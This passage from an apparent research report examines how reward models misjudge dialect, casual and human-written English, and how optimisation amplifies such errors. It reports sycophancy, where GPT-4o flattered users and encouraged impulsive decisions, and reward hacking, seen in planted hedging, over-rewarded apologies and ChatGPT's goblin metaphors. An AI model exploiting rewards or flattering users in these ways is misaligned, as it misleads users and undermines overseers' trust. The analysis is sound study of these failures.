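If reward models penalise translated replies only because they look misspelled, random spelling errors should have the same effect. *Rejected Dialects* doesn't include this comparison, and Yang made it for language models but not for reward scores. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) includes it for a task in which language models associate a text with traits of its writer. The researchers altered each word of a standard German text with 50% probability, then compared the bias against this noisy text with the bias against real dialect. For every trait except "friendly", all the large models they compared were more biased against the dialect.

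Yang's results for chat models support the same conclusion. Translating reasoning questions into African American Language lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, whereas random character changes and translation into other languages lowered it by 0.04 to 1.2 points. Language models therefore don't treat dialect merely as text with errors. Reward models start from the same kind of pretrained model and might inherit this, but the rule-based translations contain both dialect and accidental errors, so the low scores those translations receive can't show whether reward models do.

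Casual wording has received less attention than dialect. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two language models as graders of mathematics, programming and essays. Of the changes in writing style, informal language lowered marks the most in every subject, despite instructions not to penalise it. The paper suggests that this bias comes from pretraining data, which is mostly formal text such as books and academic papers, while informal text more often comes from low-quality sources. This explanation is plausible but untested.

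The graders were asked for marks and had no scoring layer trained on preferences. They also marked schoolwork, where many teachers would expect formal language unless the instructions said otherwise. A reward model could score "sorry, my bad" too low for the same reason, but the experiment doesn't measure that.

### Human writing and machine writing

Human writing can be unfamiliar to a reward model even in formal, standard English. In *ReMoDetect*, Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) found that reward models tend to score human writing lower than text by chat models. The difference was large enough that they proposed using reward models to detect machine-written text.

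They measured the difference with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. A value of 50% would mean no difference. A small reward model from OpenAssistant, with no extra training, reached 92.8% on short stories by people and by GPT-4. It averaged 79.0% across stories, news and biomedical text, which implies an average of about 72% for news and biomedical text. The scores overlap considerably, so a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the human texts as machine-written caught only 16.7% of GPT-4's.

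Lee and colleagues found a difference in the same direction with three other reward models, two built on Gemma and one on Llama 3, but tested these only on stories. The larger Gemma model separated human from machine stories better than the smaller one, so the difference did not disappear with size. With the OpenAssistant model, the gap was wider for essays and stories than for biomedical text, which experts had written. Further training to prefer machine text raised the average AUROC for detecting GPT-4 text to 97.9%, but that result is for a purpose-built detector, not an ordinary reward model.

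The human and machine texts in these comparisons are the same type of writing but differ in content. The score gap could therefore reflect quality, style, length or content. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models pick up traces of which model wrote a reply, so such traces may be another cause.

### Whether machine text is simply better

Developers train chat models to produce text that people prefer, so an accurate reward model should often give the models' text high scores. Lee and colleagues compare this to a Go program that is trained to win and ends up beating human experts. On this view, the reward model is right to score GPT-4's stories higher, because the average human story on the internet may be less polished. Checking this would require people's ratings of the same texts, which *ReMoDetect* doesn't report.

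A machine translation can score higher than a better human one. In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) studied automatic measures that score a translation or summary without comparing it to a human version. One of them, Prism-src, uses the average log-probability that a translation model gives to the text. In one example, a German sentence says that a man isn't ill but has a bad hangover. The German word for "hangover" also means "tomcat", and a machine translation says that he has "one powerful cat". The correct human translation scored −1.6, and the machine translation scored higher, at −0.4. The researchers had searched for the output that Prism-src rated highest, so the example doesn't show how often such errors occur.

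The problem also affected ordinary translation systems that did not search for high-scoring translations. For German to English, all but one scored above the human translations. A second measure, COMET-QE, showed this bias less often. Deutsch and colleagues suspect this is because its training data included human judgements of human translations. Preference data for reward models rarely include judgements of human writing.

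*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares 100 human stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum with 100 stories from five recent chat models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote 20 each. With authorship hidden, 115 people and a judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities. The table gives average ratings for some of these qualities.

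| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities, while people did so only on authenticity and elaboration. On six qualities, including originality and creativity, the judge gave every AI story the maximum score.

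However, counting significant results makes people and the judge look more different than they are. People's average ratings favoured the AI stories on 10 of the 11 qualities. The judge reversed people's order only on surprise, where people's preference for the human stories was not significant. On overall creativity, the gap was about the same for people (0.11) as for the judge (0.10), but only the judge's gap was significant because its ratings varied less. Averaged over all the qualities, the AI stories led by about 0.14 points in people's ratings and 0.40 in the judge's. The results give some support to the claim that machine text is better, but suggest that the judge exaggerated the difference.

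The judge was also poor at telling which human stories people liked. The rank correlation between its ratings of these stories and people's ratings was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Some of this disagreement must come from noise in the human ratings, since each story had only about two.

The study has other limitations as evidence about casual English. About 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers, and the stories were available in Italian and English. Anyone who read a human story in Italian read Gemini 3 Pro's translation, which may have smoothed out the writer's style. The human and AI stories also answered different prompts. Tutone and colleagues tested one judge and no reward models, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gap in *ReMoDetect* is an error.

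### Toxicity detectors and casual speech

Researchers have studied dialect errors for longer in toxicity detectors, which flag rude or hateful text, than in reward models. These errors are false positives, where the detector flags harmless text, rather than misrankings. In the best-known early work, Sap and colleagues (2019) found that text in African American Language is labeled toxic at disproportionately high rates in toxicity datasets.

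*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) draws on earlier work to describe two causes of bias in toxicity detectors. Crowdworkers who don't know a dialect often mistake harmless text in it for toxic text. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are more common in toxic examples than in others. A detector trained on such data can lower its loss by treating dialect or the name of a group as a sign of toxicity.

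Xu and colleagues measured the effect of using such data to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, less toxic. They used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model seems to be choosing among. One method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in mainstream English and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Without a second method, whose strength could be adjusted, perplexity was about three times as high on African American Language as on mainstream English. With that method at high strength, it was almost 400 times as high.

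The last figure comes from an extreme setting, and even higher strengths made perplexity nearly infinite. But crowdworkers who compared continuations of tweets also found that the detoxified models did worse on topic, fluency and style after prompts in African American Language than after prompts in mainstream English.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They filtered the training documents with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, and the strictest filter kept only 22% of them. Filtering reduced measured toxicity but also made the model worse at predicting text by and about marginalised groups.

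After strong detoxification, people often disagreed with the detector's remaining high scores. This follows from the precision formula for refusal detectors, because truly toxic texts had become rare. Perspective was also trained on people's online comments, so machine-written text was outside its training domain. The standard test caused further errors by cutting texts off after 20 tokens, sometimes in the middle of a word, so a harmless word that begins with "ass" could look like an insult.

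Later systems still make mistakes of this kind. *How AI Fails* (2025) reports that a toxicity model flagged harmless posts in African American English more often than harmless posts in standard English at almost every threshold. But the median score of the African American English posts was only about 0.05, so a high threshold would leave most of them unflagged. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) examined comments that GPT-4o flagged but people had judged harmless. Some of these comments contained no offensive terms, so profanity can't be the only trigger.

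Seeing the whole conversation seems to help a model judge toxicity. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) studied discussions among programmers, who often express frustration with code. A specialised detector built on BERT tended to flag isolated complaints without considering the discussion around them. A language model that labelled whole conversations did better. Human reviewers checked 200 conversations it had labelled toxic and found that only 7 were not.

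Toxicity detectors probably make these mistakes for a different reason than reward models. Toxicity datasets contain a lot of casual speech and dialect, often with skewed labels, so a detector can learn a consistent but wrong association. Public preference datasets contain very little African American Language, so a reward model may learn no consistent rule about it. That would fit the results from Yang and from the human-written pairs in Mire and colleagues, where the direction of the preference depends on the model.

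## What happens when a model is trained on the misjudgements

A reward model that overscores one phrase does limited harm while it only grades a fixed set of texts. Once a policy trains on its scores, the phrase becomes more common, because training reinforces whatever scores highly, whether or not the score is deserved. Training also shifts the policy's outputs away from the text the reward model learned from, which makes the problem worse and leads to over-optimisation.

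### How a rare error becomes common

Best-of-n sampling, the simplest form of optimisation, generates n replies to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose 1 reply in 100 contains an overscored phrase. The chance that at least one of n replies contains it is 1 − 0.99^n, or about 47% for 64 replies. If the phrase adds enough points to beat every reply without it, it appears in 47% of the final outputs instead of 1%, although the policy hasn't changed.

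| Replies per prompt (n) | Chance that at least one has the phrase | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.6 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.8 |
| 64 | 47% | 3.2 |
| 256 | 92% | 4.5 |

The last column gives the KL divergence, which measures how far selection moves the outputs from the original policy. It is the average, over the new outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its original probability. For best-of-n sampling, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

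In an idealised version of reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, training multiplies the policy's probability of each reply by e^(s × score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A weaker penalty means a larger s. If a phrase adds one undeserved point to a reply's score and the replies are otherwise alike, training multiplies the odds of the phrase by e^s. A phrase that starts in 1% of replies ends up in 2.7% when s is 1, 60% when s is 5 and 99.6% when s is 10.

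An undeserved penalty has the opposite effect. If a tenth of replies ought to contain an apology, but the reward model takes one point off for it, the share falls below one in a thousand when s is 5. Users might not notice that apologies have gone, though they would soon notice a phrase that appears in most replies. New comparisons of the policy's replies would then contain almost no apologies, leaving little data to correct the reward model.

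*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologetic replies too highly. The policy produced more and more of these replies until training collapsed. The paper gives only this one example and does not report how often the problem occurred or how large the bonus was. Still, the example shows that reward models do not always penalise apologies, and it is consistent with the high scores that the GPT-J reward model gave to "You're right".

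### The gold-and-proxy experiment

Measuring over-optimisation requires judging the quality of the policy's replies at many stages of training, and human judgements on that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the reply it scored higher as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored its replies with the gold model.

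As optimisation continued, the proxy's scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly it turns into a loss. Their values differ by method. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gain then peaks at 1.25 when d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 replies. At d = 4 the gain has fallen to 0.8, although the proxy score is still rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

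Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In this setup, penalising KL divergence during reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early.

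The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits policies trained directly on preference pairs when GPT-4's judgements replace gold scores. Correcting for length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

The gold model is also a weakness of the original design, because it is a reward model too and may share errors with the proxies. The experiment can't detect shared errors. If both the gold model and the proxy undervalued casual English, a policy that stopped using it would appear to improve.

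### Why the true score falls

Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Then each extra point of proxy score brings an average gold gain of

variance of gold score / (variance of gold score + variance of noise)

If the variances are equal, the gain is half a point. Optimisation improves the replies less than it appears to, but it never makes them worse on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mostly to distribution shift. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. This explanation is their interpretation of the curves, and they didn't test it separately.

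Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured the shift directly in a toy problem. The policy chose points on a plane, and a very small neural network learned to predict a bumpy reward from comparisons of the starting policy's choices. The network ranked those choices accurately, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved away from them. The true reward rose at first, then fell.

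More comparisons from the starting policy might not have helped. A simple model can't match the true reward everywhere, so its best fit depends on where the data lie, just as the best straight-line fit to a curve depends on which part of the curve is fitted. This can happen even without underspecification.

Ackermann and colleagues also gave more weight to old comparisons that resembled the current policy's replies. In one set of runs on a summarisation task, their method raised the share of summaries that a gold model preferred to reference summaries from 59.6% to 71.7%. However, the method also measured the policy's movement from its latest version instead of the original one, and that change alone raised the share to 67.5%. Most of the gain therefore isn't evidence that the reward model had become inaccurate.

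### What more comparisons can buy

The early experiments used GPT-3 models and found no clear rule for the effect of more data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score achieved with any number of replies.

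This peak grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(ln M) by only 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation between training sets. A formula with ln M explained 99.0%, so those results don't distinguish the two, but the square root fitted better in the tests with larger proxies.

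A theoretical argument leads to the same rule. If the quality of replies follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, no method can achieve an average gain larger than

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the limit on KL divergence, and p is the share of possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the ceiling. With few comparisons, a larger K doesn't raise the ceiling and risks over-optimisation, so Aouad and colleagues recommend a K of about ln(pM).

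Unfamiliar language can lower p, and with it the recommended K. With 300,000 comparisons that all bear on the prompt, K is about 12.6. If only one in a thousand does, as might be true for a casual message to a colleague, K falls to 5.7. These figures are rough because the theory simplifies by assuming a bell curve and a single value of p. Still, they suggest that a policy could safely move much less on casual messages than on ordinary questions. The experiment didn't test this, because one chat model wrote all the replies.

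### Different scores for equally good replies

A reward model can cause trouble even if it almost always ranks good replies above bad ones. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call a model oversensitive if it gives clearly different scores to equally good replies. They separate two measures:

discriminative ability = P(better reply scores higher by more than ε)

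specificity = P(two equally good replies score within ε of each other)

One of their prompts is a request for the name of a winner at Wimbledon 2019. Novak Djokovic won the men's singles and Robert Farah the men's doubles, so both names are correct. The first Skywork reward model gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3, which is lower than the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, who didn't win a title that year.

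A small gap can matter as much as a large one, because many training methods use relative scores. GRPO, a common method, takes each reply's score, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four replies score 2.00, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.04, the last score becomes +1.7 and the others become −0.6. A last score of 6.00 would give the same results. When "I apologise for the mistake" scores slightly above "sorry, my bad" and nothing else separates the replies, training pushes the policy towards the formal wording.

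The proposed remedy estimates the noise in each reply's score by scoring the reply several times with small random parts of the network switched off. It then groups replies whose scores probably differ little and gives every reply in a group the same whole-number reward. The table shows results on questions with several correct answers, with ε set at about a tenth of the spread of scores for each prompt.

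| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Discriminative ability, grouped | Specificity, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 97.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 96.0% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 82.6% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 85.4% | 56.0% |

Before grouping, all four models scored most pairs of equally good answers differently. Grouping helped, but for GRM it also removed many useful distinctions.

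To test how such differences affect a policy, Viswanathan and colleagues planted a preference for hedging words such as "possibly" in a reward model's training data. In 80% of the training pairs, one reply followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the other 20%, the replies were equally correct and the hedged one was preferred. A policy trained on the resulting reward model improved at first, then followed instructions less well as it hedged more. By step 112, it used "possibly" repeatedly in its answer to a riddle. Grouping the scores reduced the hedging and kept the policy better at the task.

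The error is partly due to a badly chosen reward, because of the planted pairs. But the training data contained no pair that set a correct plain answer against an incorrect hedged one, so nothing in it directly showed how much to reward hedging relative to correctness. Replies full of "possibly" were probably also rare in the data, in which case distribution shift made the error worse.

In tests with the four existing reward models, grouping improved the policy by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and made no significant difference in the other 14. In one of those 14, average mathematics accuracy fell from 51.6% to 33.4%, but the fall wasn't significant because a single failed run out of three caused it.

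### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI has published accounts of two deployed models that picked up unwanted habits from their rewards. These accounts can show that a habit reached real users and sometimes where it was concentrated. They are weaker evidence about causes, because OpenAI doesn't report training an otherwise identical model without the suspect reward. The reward models aren't public, so outsiders can't test them on other text.

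OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" rose 175% and "gremlin" 52%. OpenAI later found that the habit was concentrated in "Nerdy", an optional personality with instructions to be playful. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

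OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets. This is good evidence of an association, but the outputs may have differed in other ways. Those with the creature words may have been more playful, which the reward was supposed to encourage. Changing only the creature word and scoring the reply again, as in the phrase tests described earlier, would show whether the word itself raised the score.

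The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI also found many examples with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and describes a loop in which a model's outputs become training data and strengthen the habit. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy setting.

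The evidence points to a badly chosen reward. It doesn't show that the scorer failed on unfamiliar text, since OpenAI doesn't report what the scorer was trained on or how its accuracy changed. When the habit spread to other settings, the policy was using what it had learned in new places, which is a different problem from the scorer making errors. A scorer that sees one reply at a time also can't detect repetition across conversations. A single mention of a goblin may be charming, and the reward may have been right about many of the replies individually.

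### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the rollout finished on April 25 and the rollback began on April 28. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

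The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. It presents this as an early assessment and gives no figures for how sycophantic the model was before or after the update.

Changing the weights on the rewards can cause such a problem even if neither reward changes. Suppose an honest reply gets 1.0 from the main reward and 0 from user ratings, while a flattering one gets 0.4 and 0.8. If user ratings count half as much as the main reward, the honest reply scores higher, 1.0 to 0.8. If they count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.2 to 1.0.

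This case too looks more like a badly chosen reward than distribution shift. The ratings came from ChatGPT's own users, so they were probably closer to ordinary use than paid annotators' comparisons. The reward based on them may have correctly predicted what people would like at that moment. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". Distribution shift could have contributed if training produced more extreme flattery than users had rated before, but OpenAI published no data on this.

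OpenAI's checks before the launch didn't prevent it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and the other evaluations generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new model in a trial seemed to like it. Such trials relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to training, so a model that had learned to please users would tend to do well in them.

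## Trials of wider training data

If a reward model misjudges casual English because it has seen too little of it, the obvious remedy is more diverse training data. A preference dataset can be made more diverse in at least four ways, which correct different errors. The counterfactual versions in the last row of the table are copies of a reply that differ in one chosen trait.

| What becomes more varied | Error this could correct | What can still go wrong |
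|---|---|---|
| The people who compare replies | The model learns the taste of a small or unusual group | Nobody has compared the kind of reply in question |
| The kinds of text they compare | The pairs don't determine the scores of casual or human-written replies | Traits may go together in the new text too |
| The language models that write the replies | The model mistakes one assistant's habits for quality | The assistants may all write alike |
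| Counterfactual versions of a reply | The model scores a trait that merely accompanies quality | Nobody may think to vary the trait that matters |

### More people and more varied replies

PRISM is the best-known attempt to widen the pool of raters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes a survey of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries, including samples chosen to match the census in the UK and the US. The raters had no guidelines on what makes a reply good. Many of the prompts concern values and controversies. Each rating is linked to a profile of the rater, so researchers can check whether different groups disagree.

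A larger pool of raters doesn't help much if the reward model ignores who is asking. If 70% of raters prefer a formal reply and 30% a casual one, a model that gives each reply the same score for everyone fits their choices best when it scores the formal reply higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Recruiting more raters makes that estimate more precise, but the ranking is still wrong for the 30% who prefer the casual reply.

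Raters also can't choose a kind of reply that nobody shows them. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the preferences of 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India with the replies of 21 language models. They prepared 60 everyday prompts with replies that expressed different values. Someone grieving, for instance, might want religious or secular comfort. Within every country, people's choices varied widely between traditional and secular values, and between security and self-expression. The models' English replies were nearly all secular and self-expressive, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

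Using more source models therefore added little variety. When a model wrote four candidate replies independently, at least one expressed traditional values in 15% of cases on average, and at least one expressed security values in 30%. These figures rose to 60% and 53% when Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write all four replies at once and make them "represent diverse values". The team also tuned language models towards each set of values with four different methods. Replies that a single model had written with the diversity prompt worked substantially better as training data than PRISM's original replies from 21 models.

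They used the same approach to collect Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons by people in the five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of replies, which helps distinguish real disagreement from careless answers. About 44% of the annotations include a written explanation.

A similar calculation shows why casual language might need the same treatment. If a share q of a model's replies are casual, the chance that exactly one of two independent replies is casual is 2q(1 − q). If q is 0.1%, a dataset the size of Community Alignment would contain about 470 such pairs. Doubling the number of comparisons would add only another 470, whereas asking the model for one casual and one formal reply would put the contrast in every pair. Zhang and colleagues varied values, not register, so this approach is untested for casual language, and the casual replies would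 still come from a chatbot.

### Learning from Reddit votes

Scott and Roberts trained the reward model KARMA on Reddit comments, which people wrote to each other. The comments came from about 14,000 communities, after explicit content and other languages were filtered out. Scott and Roberts hoped that votes would reflect humour, tone and relevance, which ordinary preference data may miss. On held-out comments, KARMA predicted whether a comment had met its vote target with 70.8% accuracy.

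Scott and Roberts then used the scores to train six language models by reinforcement learning, once on ordinary chat prompts and once on Reddit conversations. The table shows their results (higher is better) on a humour test and on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions.

| Model | Humour: before | Humour: chat | Humour: Reddit | Truthfulness: before | Truthfulness: chat | Truthfulness: Reddit |
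|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.527 | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.535 | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| Llama 8B | 0.509 | 0.512 | 0.516 | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.489 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.501 | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.499 | 0.510 | 0.515 | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

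Training on chat prompts improved every model's humour score, but the gains were tiny. If the scores are accuracies on a balanced yes-or-no test, all the models stayed close to chance. The training also improved sentiment classification in five of the six models and reduced toxicity in five of the six.

All six models became less truthful after training on chat prompts. They never saw a Reddit comment during this training, so the reward itself seems to be responsible. Simple forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because general knowledge fell by at most 0.01 on another test. Scott and Roberts conclude that votes reflect something other than accuracy. They describe the loss of truthfulness as consistent across all conditions, but the three Pythia models became more truthful after training on Reddit conversations.

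A second reward model could also see which community a comment came from and when it was posted. It predicted votes better than the original, with an AUROC of 0.772 against 0.750. But training Falcon 1B on its scores lowered Falcon's humour score to 0.491 and raised its toxicity from 0.058 to 0.100, whereas training on the original reward model's scores reduced toxicity to 0.041. This is probably because a community's name helps to predict votes on Reddit but contains no information about how to talk to people elsewhere.

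This is a useful warning against choosing a reward model by its accuracy on familiar data, but the evidence comes mostly from one small policy. Pythia 1B, the only other policy tested, had slightly worse humour but lower toxicity.

None of these tests covers apologies, and votes may be a poor guide to how good an apology is. The votes come from onlookers, who may enjoy a joke at the original poster's expense. An apology to a colleague is read only by that colleague, who doesn't vote on it.

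### Larger and cleaner collections

The strongest evidence that more training data helps comes from Skywork-Reward-V2, which Liu and colleagues trained on 26 million pairs selected from their collection of 40 million. The version built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. An earlier Skywork model, built on the same language model but trained on a much smaller dataset, averaged 69.1.

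The improvement was especially large on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of correct and incorrect replies. In its hard items, the correct reply has the plainer style. The earlier model got 49.3% of these right, close to chance, and the new one got 86.5%. A model that is less influenced by elaborate formatting should score short, plain messages more fairly. Model size also mattered, since the smallest new model, with 0.6 billion parameters, got only 54.8% of the hard items right.

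More data alone did not produce these gains. In an earlier version of the experiment, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the small starting set did not improve results. Training on about 290,000 checked pairs, however, was enough to beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Liu and colleagues also compared ways of checking the labels. Using language models without human guidance raised the average score by just 0.1 points. The next table shows the results when people checked the labels with different amounts of help.

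| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting set | 71.0 |
| Plus pairs checked by people who saw only the conversation and the replies | 71.4 |
| Plus pairs checked by people who also had notes on the task and guidelines | 72.1 |
| Plus pairs checked under the full procedure, with search engines and other tools | 74.2 |

The gain of 0.4 points could be noise, because the three batches of pairs gave results up to 0.6 points apart before the checking. The gain of 3.2 points is less likely to be noise, and it suggests that careful fact-checking could prevent errors like the one Bai and colleagues found with the question about US elections.

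Their procedure also looks for more data where the reward model is weak. If the model gives the correct choice in a human-checked pair a probability p, the number of similar pairs to fetch is

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, otherwise

In the example of the colleague's slides, the reward model gave the apology a probability of 0.18, so the procedure would fetch eight similar pairs, compared with two at a probability of 0.82. But this only works if the human-checked set contains such an apology and the wider pool contains others like it, which a pool of assistant replies may not.

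The seven benchmarks also consist largely of assistant replies, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the new models judge human messages. The models have faults even on assistant replies, such as the preference for invented details that Wang and colleagues found.

### Pairs built to break a shortcut

Researchers can write the contrasting examples they need rather than hope that a large dataset contains them. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

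The researchers first measured how often reward models disagree with people. A language model rewrote a reply to add one trait, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because both versions had been rewritten, comparing them largely cancels the effects of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 such pairs per trait. Reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

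The reward models exaggerated patterns in their training data. When only one of two replies contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time, which fits a weight of only ln(0.544/0.456) ≈ 0.18. Averaged over the five traits, the correlation between having more of a trait and being chosen was −0.12 for people's choices on the test pairs and +0.36 for the reward models'.

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected for a preference for jargon by taking training pairs in which neither reply had any, having GPT-4o add jargon to the rejected reply, and keeping the original chosen reply as the winner. They did the same for the other traits, then trained the reward models further on these pairs mixed with ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

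| Trait | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Flattery | +3.8 points |
| Lists | +4.7 points |

The average fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores barely changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases, for lists and flattery, to overcorrection, because the original models did not favour either more than people did.

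The two-feature model shows why overcorrection is likely. If w₁ is the weight on quality and w₂ the weight on the trait, the margin of the new pair is w₁ − w₂. Lowering w₂ reduces the loss even after w₂ has passed zero, so the pair sets no lower limit on w₂. For apologies, this recipe would be harmful because it would produce more of the pairs that originally left the penalty undetermined.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that separates quality from style more carefully. A language model lists the attributes that should matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance, then rewrites a reply to make one of them better or worse while changing as little else as possible. Training on these pairs, with the better version marked as preferred, teaches the reward model to score replies on those attributes.

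Other pairs teach it what to ignore. Crome takes two replies, puts them under an unrelated question and labels them a tie, since neither answers it. For a margin Δ, the loss on a tie is

tie loss = −½ [ln P(first preferred) + ln P(second preferred)] = ½ [ln(1 + e^−Δ) + ln(1 + e^Δ)]

For a pair labelled as a tie, the loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Crome keeps only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model predicts incorrectly or with low confidence.

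The table shows average RewardBench accuracy for models with a scoring layer, all trained on UltraFeedback. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs.

| Base model | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

Much of Crome's overall gain in accuracy over RRM came from safety items, and accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly. On reWordBench, which alters the text of RewardBench without changing its meaning, a Crome model that compares replies directly did better than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. It still lost 19.8% of its accuracy when the wording changed, only slightly less than the 21.5% RRM lost.

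### An apology in four versions

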